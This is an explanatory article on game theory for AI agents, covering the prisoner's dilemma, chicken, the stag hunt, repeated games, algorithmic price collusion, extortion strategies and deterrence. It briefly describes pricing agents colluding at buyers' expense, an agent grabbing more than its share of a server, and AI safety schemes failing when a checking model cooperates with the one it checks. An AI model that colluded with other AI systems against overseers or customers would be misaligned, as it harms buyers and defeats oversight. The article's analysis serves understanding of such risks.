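# Games between AI agents and when they lead to cooperation, collusion or deterrence

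## Two-player games and what counts as cooperation, collusion and deterrence

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Since it took shape in the 1940s, economists, political scientists and biologists have applied it to price competition, arms races and contests between animals. Researchers now apply it to AI agents, which are programs that act toward a goal with little human direction. These agents increasingly interact with agents that work for somebody else. For example, one shop's pricing program responds to a rival's, a buyer's agent bargains with a seller's, and agents with different owners use the same servers. People who build or regulate these systems want to know whether the agents will cooperate, whether that cooperation will come at customers' expense, and whether the prospect of retaliation will keep the agents from harming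 one another.

A game consists of players, the actions open to each player, and payoffs, which are numbers that rank the possible outcomes for each player. A strategy specifies an action for every situation the player could meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses a river with three bridges to show how a game differs from an ordinary decision. A traveller who only wants to get across compares the dangers of the bridges and takes the safest. A fugitive whose armed pursuer waits at the far end of one bridge cannot choose this way, because the pursuer can also work out which bridge is safest.

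### The prisoner's dilemma

Police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each the same deal. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, each serves a medium sentence, and if both stay silent, each serves a short one. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied a game with this structure by having two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the prison story to explain the game to an audience of psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

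Game theorists call staying silent "cooperating" (with the other prisoner, that is) and confessing "defecting". With points in place of prison years, and the row player's points first in each cell, the game looks like this:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard names: the temptation (T = 5) for defecting alone, the reward (R = 3) for mutual cooperation, the punishment (P = 1) for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff (S = 0) for cooperating alone. A game with these four payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S.

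If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives Row more in both cases, so it is Row's dominant action. The game is symmetric, so defecting is also dominant for Column, and both players end up with 1.

Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing their own alone. A player who switches to cooperation while the other defects drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could switch to defection and go from 3 to 5. But moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would raise both players' payoffs from 1 to 3. This would be a Pareto improvement, which is a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. Outcomes that can't be improved in this way lie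 on the "Pareto frontier". Mutual defection is the only one of the table's four cells that is not on it.

The prisoners would still have reason to defect if they could talk to each other. Suppose they meet beforehand and promise each other silence. Each still does better by breaking the promise, whether or not the other keeps it. Letting Column choose after seeing Row's move doesn't help either. Column would defect whether Row cooperated (5 beats 3) or defected (1 beats 0). Row can foresee this, so Row expects 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and defects. To cooperate, the players need something that isn't in the payoff table, such as an agreement that somebody enforces, or further rounds in which today's defection has consequences.

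### Chicken and the stag hunt

In chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Row goes straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Neither action is dominant in chicken. If the other driver swerves, going straight is better (+1 against 0), and if the other driver goes straight, swerving is far better (−1 against −10). The game has two equilibria in which neither driver randomizes, and in each of them one driver swerves and the other goes straight. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves, which is why chicken is the usual model for confrontations and why so much of its theory concerns threats.

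The stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

This game too has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare, but here both players prefer the same one, hunting stag. If one player hunts stag, the other does better by hunting stag too, because that is worth 4 and hunting hare is worth 3. The difficulty is that each player may doubt that the other will hunt stag. If Row thinks Column will hunt stag with probability p, then hunting stag is worth 4p to Row on average and hunting hare is worth 3 for certain, so stag is the better choice only when p is above three-quarters. At even odds, stag is worth only 2 on average,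 so hare is better.

What anyone can do about a situation depends largely on which of these games it resembles. In a stag hunt, reassuring each player that the other will cooperate may be enough, but in a single prisoner's dilemma, a player who is sure of the other's cooperation still does better by defecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that some game theorists think the stag hunt is the better model of cooperation in general, because a true prisoner's dilemma has no cooperative equilibrium.

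### Two sellers, and who pays for their cooperation

Price competition fits the same templates. Suppose two shops sell an identical product that costs them $10 a unit. Each of 1,000 buyers buys one unit from the cheaper shop, and the buyers split evenly if the prices match. Each shop can charge $16 or $14.

If both shops charge $16, each sells 500 units at a margin of $6 and earns $3,000. If one cuts its price to $14, it sells all 1,000 units at a margin of $4 and earns $4,000, while its rival earns nothing. If both charge $14, each earns $2,000. With only these two prices to choose from, each shop earns more at $14 whatever its rival charges, so both charge $14. Both would earn more if they both charged $16, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperate" means charging the high price and "defect" means charging the low one.

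The result depends on the size of the cut. If the only lower price were $12, a shop that undercut its rival would earn $2,000, less than the $3,000 it earns by matching the high price, so the market would be a stag hunt. Real sellers can usually cut a price by a few cents, so the prisoner's dilemma fits better.

Moving from $14 to $16 is a Pareto improvement for the shops, which together earn $6,000 instead of $4,000. The extra $2,000 comes from the buyers, who pay $16,000 in total instead of $14,000 and whose payoffs are not in the matrix. If some buyers stopped buying at $16, buyers as a group would lose more than the shops gained. Economists call a price above the one-shot equilibrium price ($14 here) "supracompetitive".

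The same play can be cooperation or collusion, and the two players' payoffs don't determine which. Collusion is cooperation among some players that harms others. Tucker's prisoners also collude when they cooperate, if we count the public, which wants robbers convicted. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the word usually also implies secrecy and often a broken law or rule. Both are hard to apply to AI systems, because it may be hard to say that a trading algorithm intends anything, and existing law may not cover what it does. Defining collusion by who is harmed avoids the question of intent but requires a judgement about whose losses count. That judgement also matters outside markets. For example, some AI safety schemes have one model check another's work, and they fail if the two models cooperate.

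### Deterrence

Deterrence means keeping another player from acting by making them expect a penalty if they do. Successful deterrence is hard to observe because the deterred action doesn't happen.

The prisoner's dilemma can show why. Suppose that any player who defects against a cooperator will afterwards lose 3 points, through a fine or through retaliation. The temptation payoff falls from 5 to 2, below the reward of 3, and the game becomes a stag hunt in which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If both players do cooperate, nobody ever pays the fine. Anyone watching sees the same moves that two players with no wish to defect would have made. A long peaceful record is therefore weak evidence that a threat is working. Better evidence comes from taking the threat away, or varying its size, and seeing whether behaviour changes, which experimenters can do far more easily than governments.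 (Whether the other side would really carry out the threat is a separate problem.)

Deterrence can also support collusion. A shop that keeps its price at $16 because it fears a price war is deterred, and its customers pay more than they would if the shops competed.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of AI agents by the agents' goals and by whether people want them to cooperate. A failure to cooperate is called miscoordination when the agents share a goal, and conflict when their goals differ. Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, as in a market.

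A small driving experiment in their report shows how capable agents can miscoordinate even when each follows a good convention. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on American rules, which have drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on Indian rules, which have them pull to the left. In 40 simulated scenes, the two specialised models failed to clear a path 31 times, while models without the special training failed twice.

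Hammond and colleagues' definition of conflict is broader than the everyday one. It covers any outcome off the Pareto frontier when goals partly diverge, so two agents that quietly defect on each other are in conflict even though neither has attacked the other. The definition is also narrower in how it treats successful threats. When one driver in chicken bullies the other into swerving, the outcome is on the frontier, because any change would leave the bully worse off. Taken literally, the definition therefore excludes extortion that succeeds at once, even though Hammond and colleagues list coercion and extortion as instances of conflict. The stag hunt is also a borderline case. Two hunters who both settle for hare have missed something they both wanted, which looks like miscoordination, but their goals aren't strictly identical, since each cares about who goes home with nothing.

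### Where an AI agent's payoffs come from

Researchers study two kinds of AI player. One is a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and shifts over time towards the actions that have brought higher rewards. In a pricing simulation, the reward is typically the profit from that round. The payoffs in the matrix are then fairly literally the agent's own, because the program is not trained on anything else. The learning can still go wrong if the program hasn't tried enough alternatives or its rival has changed in the meantime.

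A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, given a goal and the means to act on it. It is usually already trained and gets the rules of the game from a written prompt. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt describes two options, lists the points for each combination of choices, and tells the model to choose "ONLY to maximize your total points over all rounds". The options are called Blue and Yellow to avoid loaded words such as "defect", which might influence the model. The payoffs are therefore part of an instruction, which the model may follow closely, loosely or hardly at all.

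The main weakness of the templates is that the numbers in the table may not be the players' actual payoffs. In the standard modern usage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a player's payoff measures whatever its behaviour consistently aims at. The argument for defection holds only if the numbers are payoffs in that sense, and an experimenter who writes "3 points" in a prompt can't be sure they are.

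Even a modest concern for the other player's points is enough to change the game. If each player values the other's points half as much as its own, mutual cooperation is worth 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, defecting alone 5, cooperating alone 2.5 and mutual defection 1.5. Defecting is still better against a cooperator, but cooperating is now better against a defector, so the payoffs have the order of chicken. Once the weight on the other player's points passes two-thirds, cooperation becomes the dominant action and no dilemma remains.

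Some language models behave as if they were playing a different game. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on games including a prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the last round of ten-round cooperation games, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten. People in comparable experiments typically cooperate in 10 to 20% of final rounds.

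Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, and adds that they may not be inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game. The second explanation seems weaker for a final round of the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting scores more and no backward reasoning is needed. Still, a model that misjudges the game can make the same moves as one that understands it and values cooperation.

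## How repetition can sustain cooperation and high prices

In a single prisoner's dilemma, neither player can reward or punish the other afterwards. Players who expect to meet again can base their next move on what happened in the last round. Game theorists call the game played in each round the stage game, and usually assume that another round follows with a fixed probability, δ. Players can expect two rounds in total if δ is 0.5, and ten if it is 0.9. δ can also represent how much players discount future payoffs. A firm that is sure to be in business next year, but values a dollar earned then at 90 cents today, also has a δ of 0.9.

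### Grim trigger

A player using the strategy "grim trigger" cooperates until either player defects, and then defects in every later round. Suppose Column uses it. If Row always cooperates, Row gets the reward R in every round. The second round happens with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on, so Row's expected total is

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

If Row defects now, it gets the temptation payoff T once. Column defects from the next round on, and Row's best reply is to keep defecting too, for the punishment payoff P each time:

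T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Row has no reason to defect if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2. Row gains 2 points now by defecting but loses 2 points in every later round, so defecting brings no net gain if the expected number of later rounds is at least one. Waiting to defect doesn't help, because Row faces the same comparison in every round.

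The threat is also credible. Once Column defects in every round, Row can do no better than defect, and the same holds for Column. Two players using grim trigger are therefore in a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means that carrying out the threat would be in each player's interest if the other defected.

### More sellers, and faster ones

The same calculation works for a market. Suppose n identical sellers all charge the monopoly price, the one that maximises their joint profit, and split that profit π equally. Each earns π/n per round, or π / (n(1 − δ)) in total. A seller that undercuts the others by a cent takes the whole market and earns almost π, once. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody earns anything again. Undercutting doesn't pay if

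π / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ π, that is, if δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. Each extra seller shrinks everyone's share of the collusive profit, while a seller who undercuts the others still gains the whole market.

In a market, a "round" is the time that rivals need to notice a price cut and respond. Take sellers who discount the future at 10% a year. If they can respond only once a year, δ is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and the condition holds for up to 11 sellers. If they can respond every month, δ is about 0.992 and the condition holds for up to 126. It would be surprising if 126 sellers really managed this, since the calculation assumes that all of them see every price and expect the same punishment. But it does explain why economists worry about pricing software that checks rivals every few minutes. (Whether such software learns to punish price cuts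 is a question for simulations.)

### The folk theorem

Threats of this kind can support much more than steady cooperation. The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. James Friedman published a version in 1971. It covers any average payoffs that the players could reach by mixing the outcomes of the stage game, provided that some Nash equilibrium of that game gives every player less. If δ is close enough to 1, the repeated game has a subgame perfect equilibrium with those average payoffs. The players follow an agreed pattern, and if anyone departs from it, they all switch to the Nash equilibrium for good.

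In 1986, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin extended the result by requiring only that each player get more than its "minmax" payoff, which is the lowest payoff that the others can force on a player who responds as well as it can. Forcing a player down to this payoff may hurt the punishers too. With three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin therefore have the players punish for a limited number of rounds and then reward those who took part. This requires payoffs to vary independently enough that the group can reward one player without rewarding another. In the prisoner's dilemma, the minmax payoff is the same as the payoff for mutual defection, so the two versions cover the same outcomes.

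Some of those outcomes are lopsided. Suppose Row always cooperates and Column defects in every third round. Row averages 2 points a round and Column about 3.67. Both do better than the 1 point they would get from mutual defection, so sufficiently patient players can sustain this arrangement in equilibrium.

The theorem is a weak basis for predictions because it allows so many equilibria. Mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium, however large δ is, since a player gains nothing by cooperating alone. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) notes that the economist Jean Tirole called the number of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". Economists have often dealt with this by assuming that firms will settle on an equilibrium that is best for them, but experiments with people don't support that assumption.

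### When the other player might not cooperate

The sucker's payoff S appears nowhere in the grim-trigger condition, because the condition assumes that Row knows Column will cooperate. Suppose instead that Row thinks Column is equally likely to play grim trigger or to defect in every round. Row chooses between the same two strategies, with these totals:

| | Column plays grim trigger | Column always defects |
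|---|---|---|
| **Row plays grim trigger** | R / (1 − δ) | S + δP / (1 − δ) |
| **Row always defects** | T + δP / (1 − δ) | P / (1 − δ) |

Grim trigger is the better choice if its row has the larger sum. The terms in δP cancel, which leaves (R − P) / (1 − δ) ≥ T − S, or

δ ≥ 1 − (R − P) / (T − S)

For the standard payoffs, this threshold is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. When δ meets this condition, game theorists call cooperation "risk dominant". Between 0.5 and 0.6, cooperation is an equilibrium, but a player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect does better by defecting. If S were −5 instead of 0, the first threshold would stay at 0.5 and the second would rise to 0.8.

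Row needs less confidence in Column as δ rises. At δ = 0.75, grim trigger is worth playing if Row thinks there is at least a 20% chance that Column will play it too. At δ = 0.9, about 6% is enough.

*The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) tested both thresholds on 266 students at New York University. The students played dozens of repeated games for money, each against a randomly chosen partner. After every round, a computer determined whether the game would continue. T, P and S were always 50, 25 and 12 points, while δ and R varied. The table gives the share of students who cooperated in the first round, averaged over all games.

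| | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **δ = 1/2** | 10% (not an equilibrium) | 19% (equilibrium only) | 39% (risk dominant) |
| **δ = 3/4** | 26% (equilibrium only) | 61% (risk dominant) | 85% (risk dominant) |

These differences grew as players gained experience. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, first-round cooperation fell from 31% in the earliest games to 22% after more than a hundred rounds. Where cooperation was also risk dominant, the rate rose from 47% to 71%.

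The 2016 survey, which pools 15 papers with 2,415 subjects, shows the same pattern. By the seventh repeated game, subjects opened with cooperation 56% of the time where it was risk dominant and 16% where it wasn't. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as in one-shot games, though some of the risk-dominant treatments also had little cooperation. For the standard payoffs, cooperation is therefore unlikely when δ is below 0.6, but exceeding that threshold isn't enough reason to expect it. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high cooperation only where δ was far above the threshold, which meant a player needed very little confidence that the other would cooperate.

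### When the players know which round is last

All of this depends on the players not knowing when the game will end. If they know they will play exactly ten rounds, both defect in round ten, as they would in a single game, because nothing follows it. Since both will defect in round ten whatever happens in round nine, neither can reward cooperation in round nine, so both defect there too. The same reasoning applies to round eight and so on back to the first round. This argument, called backward induction, also rules out cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma of 10,000 rounds.

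The argument holds only if the stage game has a single equilibrium. In a stag hunt with a known end, players can still threaten to hunt hare in the last rounds, because hunting hare is also an equilibrium.

People don't reason all the way back from the last round. In games with a fixed length, subjects often cooperate early on, and their cooperation then collapses near the end, which the 2016 survey describes as a hallmark of such games. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005) found more cooperation in games that ended at random than in fixed-length games with the same expected length.

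David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that selfish, rational players can produce this pattern if they are slightly unsure about each other. In one of their models, a player might be committed to tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The arithmetic is shorter with grim trigger. Suppose there are N rounds, and Column is committed to grim trigger with probability q and otherwise always defects.

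If Row defects in the first round, it can get at most 5 + (N − 1) points against the grim-trigger player and N against the defector. If Row instead cooperates until Column defects or the last round arrives, it gets 3(N − 1) + 5 against the grim-trigger player and N − 1 against the defector, since it loses a point in finding out whom it faces. Cooperating gains 2N − 2 points against the grim-trigger player and loses 1 against the defector, so Row does at least as well on average by cooperating if q is at least 1 / (2N − 1). That threshold is a third in a two-round game, about 5% in a ten-round game and about 0.5% in a hundred-round game.

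A Column who isn't committed to any strategy can collect 3 points a round until near the end by imitating the grim-trigger player. If it defects early, Row learns that it isn't that player and defects for the rest of the game. So even a selfish Column has a reason to build a reputation for cooperating, and Row has a reason to cooperate too. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects stays below a fixed limit however long the game is, so in a long game the players cooperate most of the time.

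Gemini 3 Pro's last-round collapse in Affonso's ten-round games fits this pattern. This doesn't show that the model reasoned this way, because people's play follows the same pattern and the model learned from text people wrote.

### Price wars that nobody started

In the games so far, each player sees exactly what the other did, but sellers often can't. When a seller's sales fall, the cause may be a rival's secret discounts or just weak demand. Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed this problem in 1984 in a model where sellers choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which falls when a rival produces more but also when demand is weak.

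A simpler version with two sellers has the same logic. In each round there is a probability a that no buyers turn up. A seller who sells nothing can't tell whether buyers stayed away or its rival undercut it. Suppose both sellers respond to a round without sales by cutting their prices to cost forever. If V is the value of colluding, then

V = (1 − a)(π/2 + δV)

because with probability 1 − a the sellers share the profit and continue, and otherwise they earn nothing from then on. Undercutting earns (1 − a)π once. Colluding is at least as good if δ ≥ 1 / (2(1 − a)). When a is 0.1, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.56. When buyers stay away half the time, the threshold is 1 and collusion is impossible.

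A permanent price war is an expensive response to a bad month, and a shorter one is usually enough to deter undercutting. With a = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, a price war must last at least two rounds to make undercutting unprofitable. The sellers then collude for ten rounds on average, have a two-round price war, and start again. They spend a sixth of their time in price wars, although both know that neither ever cheats. They still need the price wars, because if they ignored rounds without sales, each could undercut the other without being punished.

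An occasional price war may therefore help sustain collusion, so it is not evidence of healthy competition. It also follows that sellers collude more easily when they can see each other's prices. In experiments by Masaki Aoyagi and Fréchette that Dal Bó and Fréchette describe, human subjects likewise cooperated more when they had a more accurate signal of what the others had done.

### Recovering from a mistake

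Players can also make mistakes, and strategies that behave alike without mistakes differ greatly after one. Besides grim trigger and tit-for-tat, a third important strategy here is "win-stay-lose-shift", which repeats its last move if that earned 5 or 3 points and switches if it earned 1 or 0. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives an equivalent rule, which is to cooperate whenever both players made the same move in the previous round.

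Suppose two players using the same strategy have been cooperating, and Row defects once by accident. In the table, C means cooperate and D means defect, and Row's move is listed first.

| | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay-lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Round of the mistake** | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| **One round later** | D, D | C, D | D, D |
| **Two rounds later** | D, D | D, C | C, C |
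| **Three rounds later** | D, D | C, D | C, C |
| **Long-run average for each** | 1 | 2.5 | 3 |

After one player defects by mistake, two players using grim trigger never return to cooperation. Two tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating until another mistake breaks the cycle. Two players using win-stay-lose-shift both defect once and then return to cooperation.

Win-stay-lose-shift does badly against a player who always defects. It cooperates every other round and averages half a point per round, while tit-for-tat loses only the first round. Win-stay-lose-shift also punishes defection mildly. With the standard payoffs, a player who deliberately defects against it gains 2 points in that round and loses 2 in the next, so defecting is worthwhile at any δ below 1. Tit-for-tat deters a single defection once δ reaches two-thirds.

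In the experiments the 2016 survey covers, people mostly used three strategies: always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat. Hardly anyone used win-stay-lose-shift.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. People submitted programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, and each program played every other. The first tournament drew 14 entries, and the second had 63, counting a random player. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won both.

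Tit for tat never outscored an opponent within a match, since it defects only after the other player has. It won because it had the highest average score across the whole field, cooperating with most opponents and losing little to the rest. Axelrod attributed its success to being "nice" (never the first to defect), quick to retaliate, forgiving, free of envy and simple.

The lesson depends on which programs compete more than its popularity suggests. For *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the original programs running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times with fresh random numbers. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the reruns. A program by Otto Borufsen, which plays much like tit-for-tat but has rules for escaping from runs of alternating or mutual defection, won another 31%.

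The programs were unusually cooperative, cooperating in 75% of their moves. Entrants knew the first tournament's results, and many had designed their programs to cooperate with tit-for-tat. When Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of moves at random, tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. When they added 209 newer strategies, without random errors, the best of the original entries was Borufsen's program, in 16th place. Eleven of the top 16 strategies had been trained by a computer rather than designed by a person. Against weaker strategies, the new winners were much less nice than Axelrod advised.

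### Extortion, and what evolution does to it

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found simple strategies that let a player force an unfair split on an opponent who is free to respond. For three decades after the tournaments, most researchers had assumed this was impossible. The strategies depend only on the previous round, and a longer memory doesn't help the opponent.

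In one example, the extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after only the opponent defected, 7/26 after only the extortioner defected, and never after mutual defection. With these probabilities, the extortioner's gain above 1 point (the payoff for mutual defection) is three times the opponent's over a long game, whatever the opponent does.

The opponent can raise its own score only by raising the extortioner's by more, and its best response is to cooperate every time. The extortioner then defects in 4 rounds out of 11 and averages about 3.73 points, while the opponent averages 1.91. An opponent that adjusts toward higher scores ends up cooperating every time. One that understands the situation can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both scores, and hope that the extortioner relents. The game then becomes a contest of commitment, much like chicken. Tit-for-tat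 belongs to the same mathematical family, with a ratio of one to one.

Extortioners do badly against each other. Each insists on three times the other's gain, which is possible only if both gain nothing, so both get 1 point. Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations whose members copy successful strategies and occasionally try new ones. In populations of more than about ten, extortioners helped break up groups of constant defectors but then gave way to more cooperative strategies, especially ones like win-stay-lose-shift.

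Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that the strategies that last are generous, the opposite of extortionate. A generous strategy rewards cooperation fully and punishes defection only mildly, so its user bears more of the loss when cooperation breaks down. Once a reasonably large population had adopted certain generous strategies, natural selection favoured no replacement, and some of these strategies could displace even win-stay-lose-shift.

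These results assume that successful strategies spread and then meet copies of themselves. Extortion does better when strategies don't meet their own copies. When Hilbe and colleagues had two separate populations play each other, the one that adapted more slowly learned to extort the other and took more than 90% of the gains.

Extortion can also work on people. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, subjects played long games against a computer program. When they knew that it was a program, extortionate programs outscored generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have earned them. Holding out for a fairer split makes sense only if the other side might give in, and the subjects may have thought that a program wouldn't.

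## Chicken, threats and deterrence in theory

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players retaliate by defecting, which is each player's best move anyway once cooperation has ended. But in chicken, carrying out a threat means crashing. The rules of chicken also don't determine which driver should yield, and most of the theory about the game is about ways to settle that.

### How often the drivers crash

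As before, both drivers get 0 if they both swerve and −10 if they crash, and if only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other +1. The game has two equilibria in which exactly one driver swerves and a third in which both randomize. If Column goes straight with probability p, Row averages −p by swerving and (1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p by going straight. Row is willing to randomize only if these are equal, so p = 0.1. The same goes for Column, so each driver goes straight 10% of the time and they crash 1% of the time. Each averages −0.1, which is worse than the 0 each would get if both always swerved.

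If the payoff from a crash is −100, each driver's probability of going straight, p, falls to 0.01, and the drivers crash on average once in 10,000 plays. In general, if the payoff from a crash is −C, p is 1/C and the probability of a crash is 1/C². Making the crash ten times worse makes it a hundred times rarer, but no finite C rules it out, because if Column were certain to swerve, Row could go straight without risk.

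This equilibrium is probably a poor prediction for a single encounter, because each player's probability of going straight depends only on the other player's payoffs. If Row would lose 100 in a crash and Column would lose 10, Row would still go straight a tenth of the time, and Column only a hundredth. Most people would expect Column to go straight more often, having less to lose. Even so, it seems that two rational drivers will sometimes crash if neither can tell which of them is going to yield.

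### Traffic lights

A traffic light solves this problem. It shows green to one driver, picked at random with equal chances, and red to the other. A driver who sees green expects the other to stop, so going is better (+1 rather than 0). A driver who sees red expects the other to go, so stopping is better (−1 rather than −10). Both therefore obey the light even if nobody enforces it, so they never crash, and each averages 0.

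The mathematician Robert Aumann introduced this idea in 1974 and called it "correlated equilibrium". Each player receives a signal that recommends an action, and no player gains by ignoring it. The signal can be anything that both players can observe, such as who arrived first. In many animal species, the owner of a territory fights for it and an intruder leaves. The opposite rule would work equally well, and in one species of spider the owner leaves.

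Private signals can give players a higher average payoff than a public signal such as a traffic light. Suppose that in a game of chicken each driver gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if they crash, and that if only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. Drivers who randomize separately average 4.67, and drivers who follow a traffic light average 4.5. They do better if a referee chooses at random among three plans (both swerve, only Row goes straight, only Column goes straight) and tells each driver only their own part. A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so swerving is worth 4 and going straight 3.5. A driver told to go straight knows the other will swerve, so going straight is worth 7 and swerving 6. Both therefore obey, and the average rises to 5.

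The players still have to accept the signal. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that two players who each expect the other to swerve will both reject a coin toss to decide who goes straight. If a crash has a payoff of -10, the toss has an expected payoff of 0, and a player who thinks the other has less than a 1/11 chance of going straight expects to do better by going straight. Players may also exaggerate their confidence to get a better deal.

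### Throwing out the steering wheel

A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve. The other driver then gets −1 by swerving or −10 by going straight, and so swerves. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) builds a theory of bargaining on moves like this, in which a player gains by giving up options.

One of Schelling's examples of commitment is a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller has no reason to believe him if he says that $16,000 is his limit. But he could make a binding bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at any higher price would then leave him worse off than not buying, so the seller can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. This works only if the seller knows about the bet and can't undo it, for example by paying the third party a modest sum to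 cancel it.

It also fails if the seller has made a similar bet. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter, where an offer binds its sender as soon as it is signed. If both sign before the other's letter arrives, their offers may be incompatible, and they lose a sale both wanted. Deciding whether to commit is then itself a game of chicken, because two drivers who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment are certain to crash.

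### When a threat deters

Deterrence has to satisfy one condition for the attacker and another for the defender. Suppose an attack would gain the attacker G, and the defender would respond with probability p by imposing a cost C. The attacker does better to hold back if

G < pC

Suppose an AI agent could gain $40 by taking more than its share of a server, and a ban would cost its owner $500. If the operator never bans agents that behave, a 10% chance of a ban is enough to deter the agent, because it costs $50 on average. But if the operator mistakenly bans 3% of agents that behave, misbehaving adds only 7 percentage points to the risk. That costs $35 on average, which is less than the $40 gain, so the agent is no longer deterred. Schelling argued more generally that a threat of destruction needs an implied promise to spare an enemy who complies.

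The defender's condition is credibility, which means that once the attack has happened, punishing it must be better for the defender than letting it pass. The economist Reinhard Selten's chain-store paradox, published in 1978, shows how a threat can meet the first condition and fail this one. A retail chain has branches in 20 towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop, and the chain decides how to respond.

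| | Competitor gets | Chain store gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Competitor stays out** | 1 | 5 |
| **Competitor enters, chain shares the market** | 2 | 2 |
| **Competitor enters, chain starts a price war** | 0 | 0 |

A competitor that enters gains 1 if the chain shares the market and loses 1 if the chain starts a price war, so it stays out if it thinks a price war is more likely than not. But once a competitor has entered, the chain gets 2 by sharing and 0 by fighting. In the last town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it shares and the competitor enters. By backward induction, the same happens in every earlier town, and the chain earns 40 in total.

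Selten accepted the logic but thought that a sensible chain store would fight. If its plan to fight in the first 17 towns kept every competitor out of them, it would earn 91. Even if ten of those 17 competitors entered and the store fought them all, it would earn 41.

In 1982, Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, showed that a slight doubt about the chain's motives can make fighting worthwhile. Let q be the probability competitors assign to the chain being one that enjoys price wars and always fights. The last competitor stays out if q is above a half. If q is lower, an ordinary chain can fight in the second-to-last town to make the last competitor more suspicious. It fights just often enough that a price war raises the last competitor's estimate to a half, so the total probability of a price war in that town is 2q. The second-to-last competitor therefore stays out if q is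 above a quarter. The threshold halves with each earlier town, so the first of 20 competitors stays out if q is above roughly one in a million.

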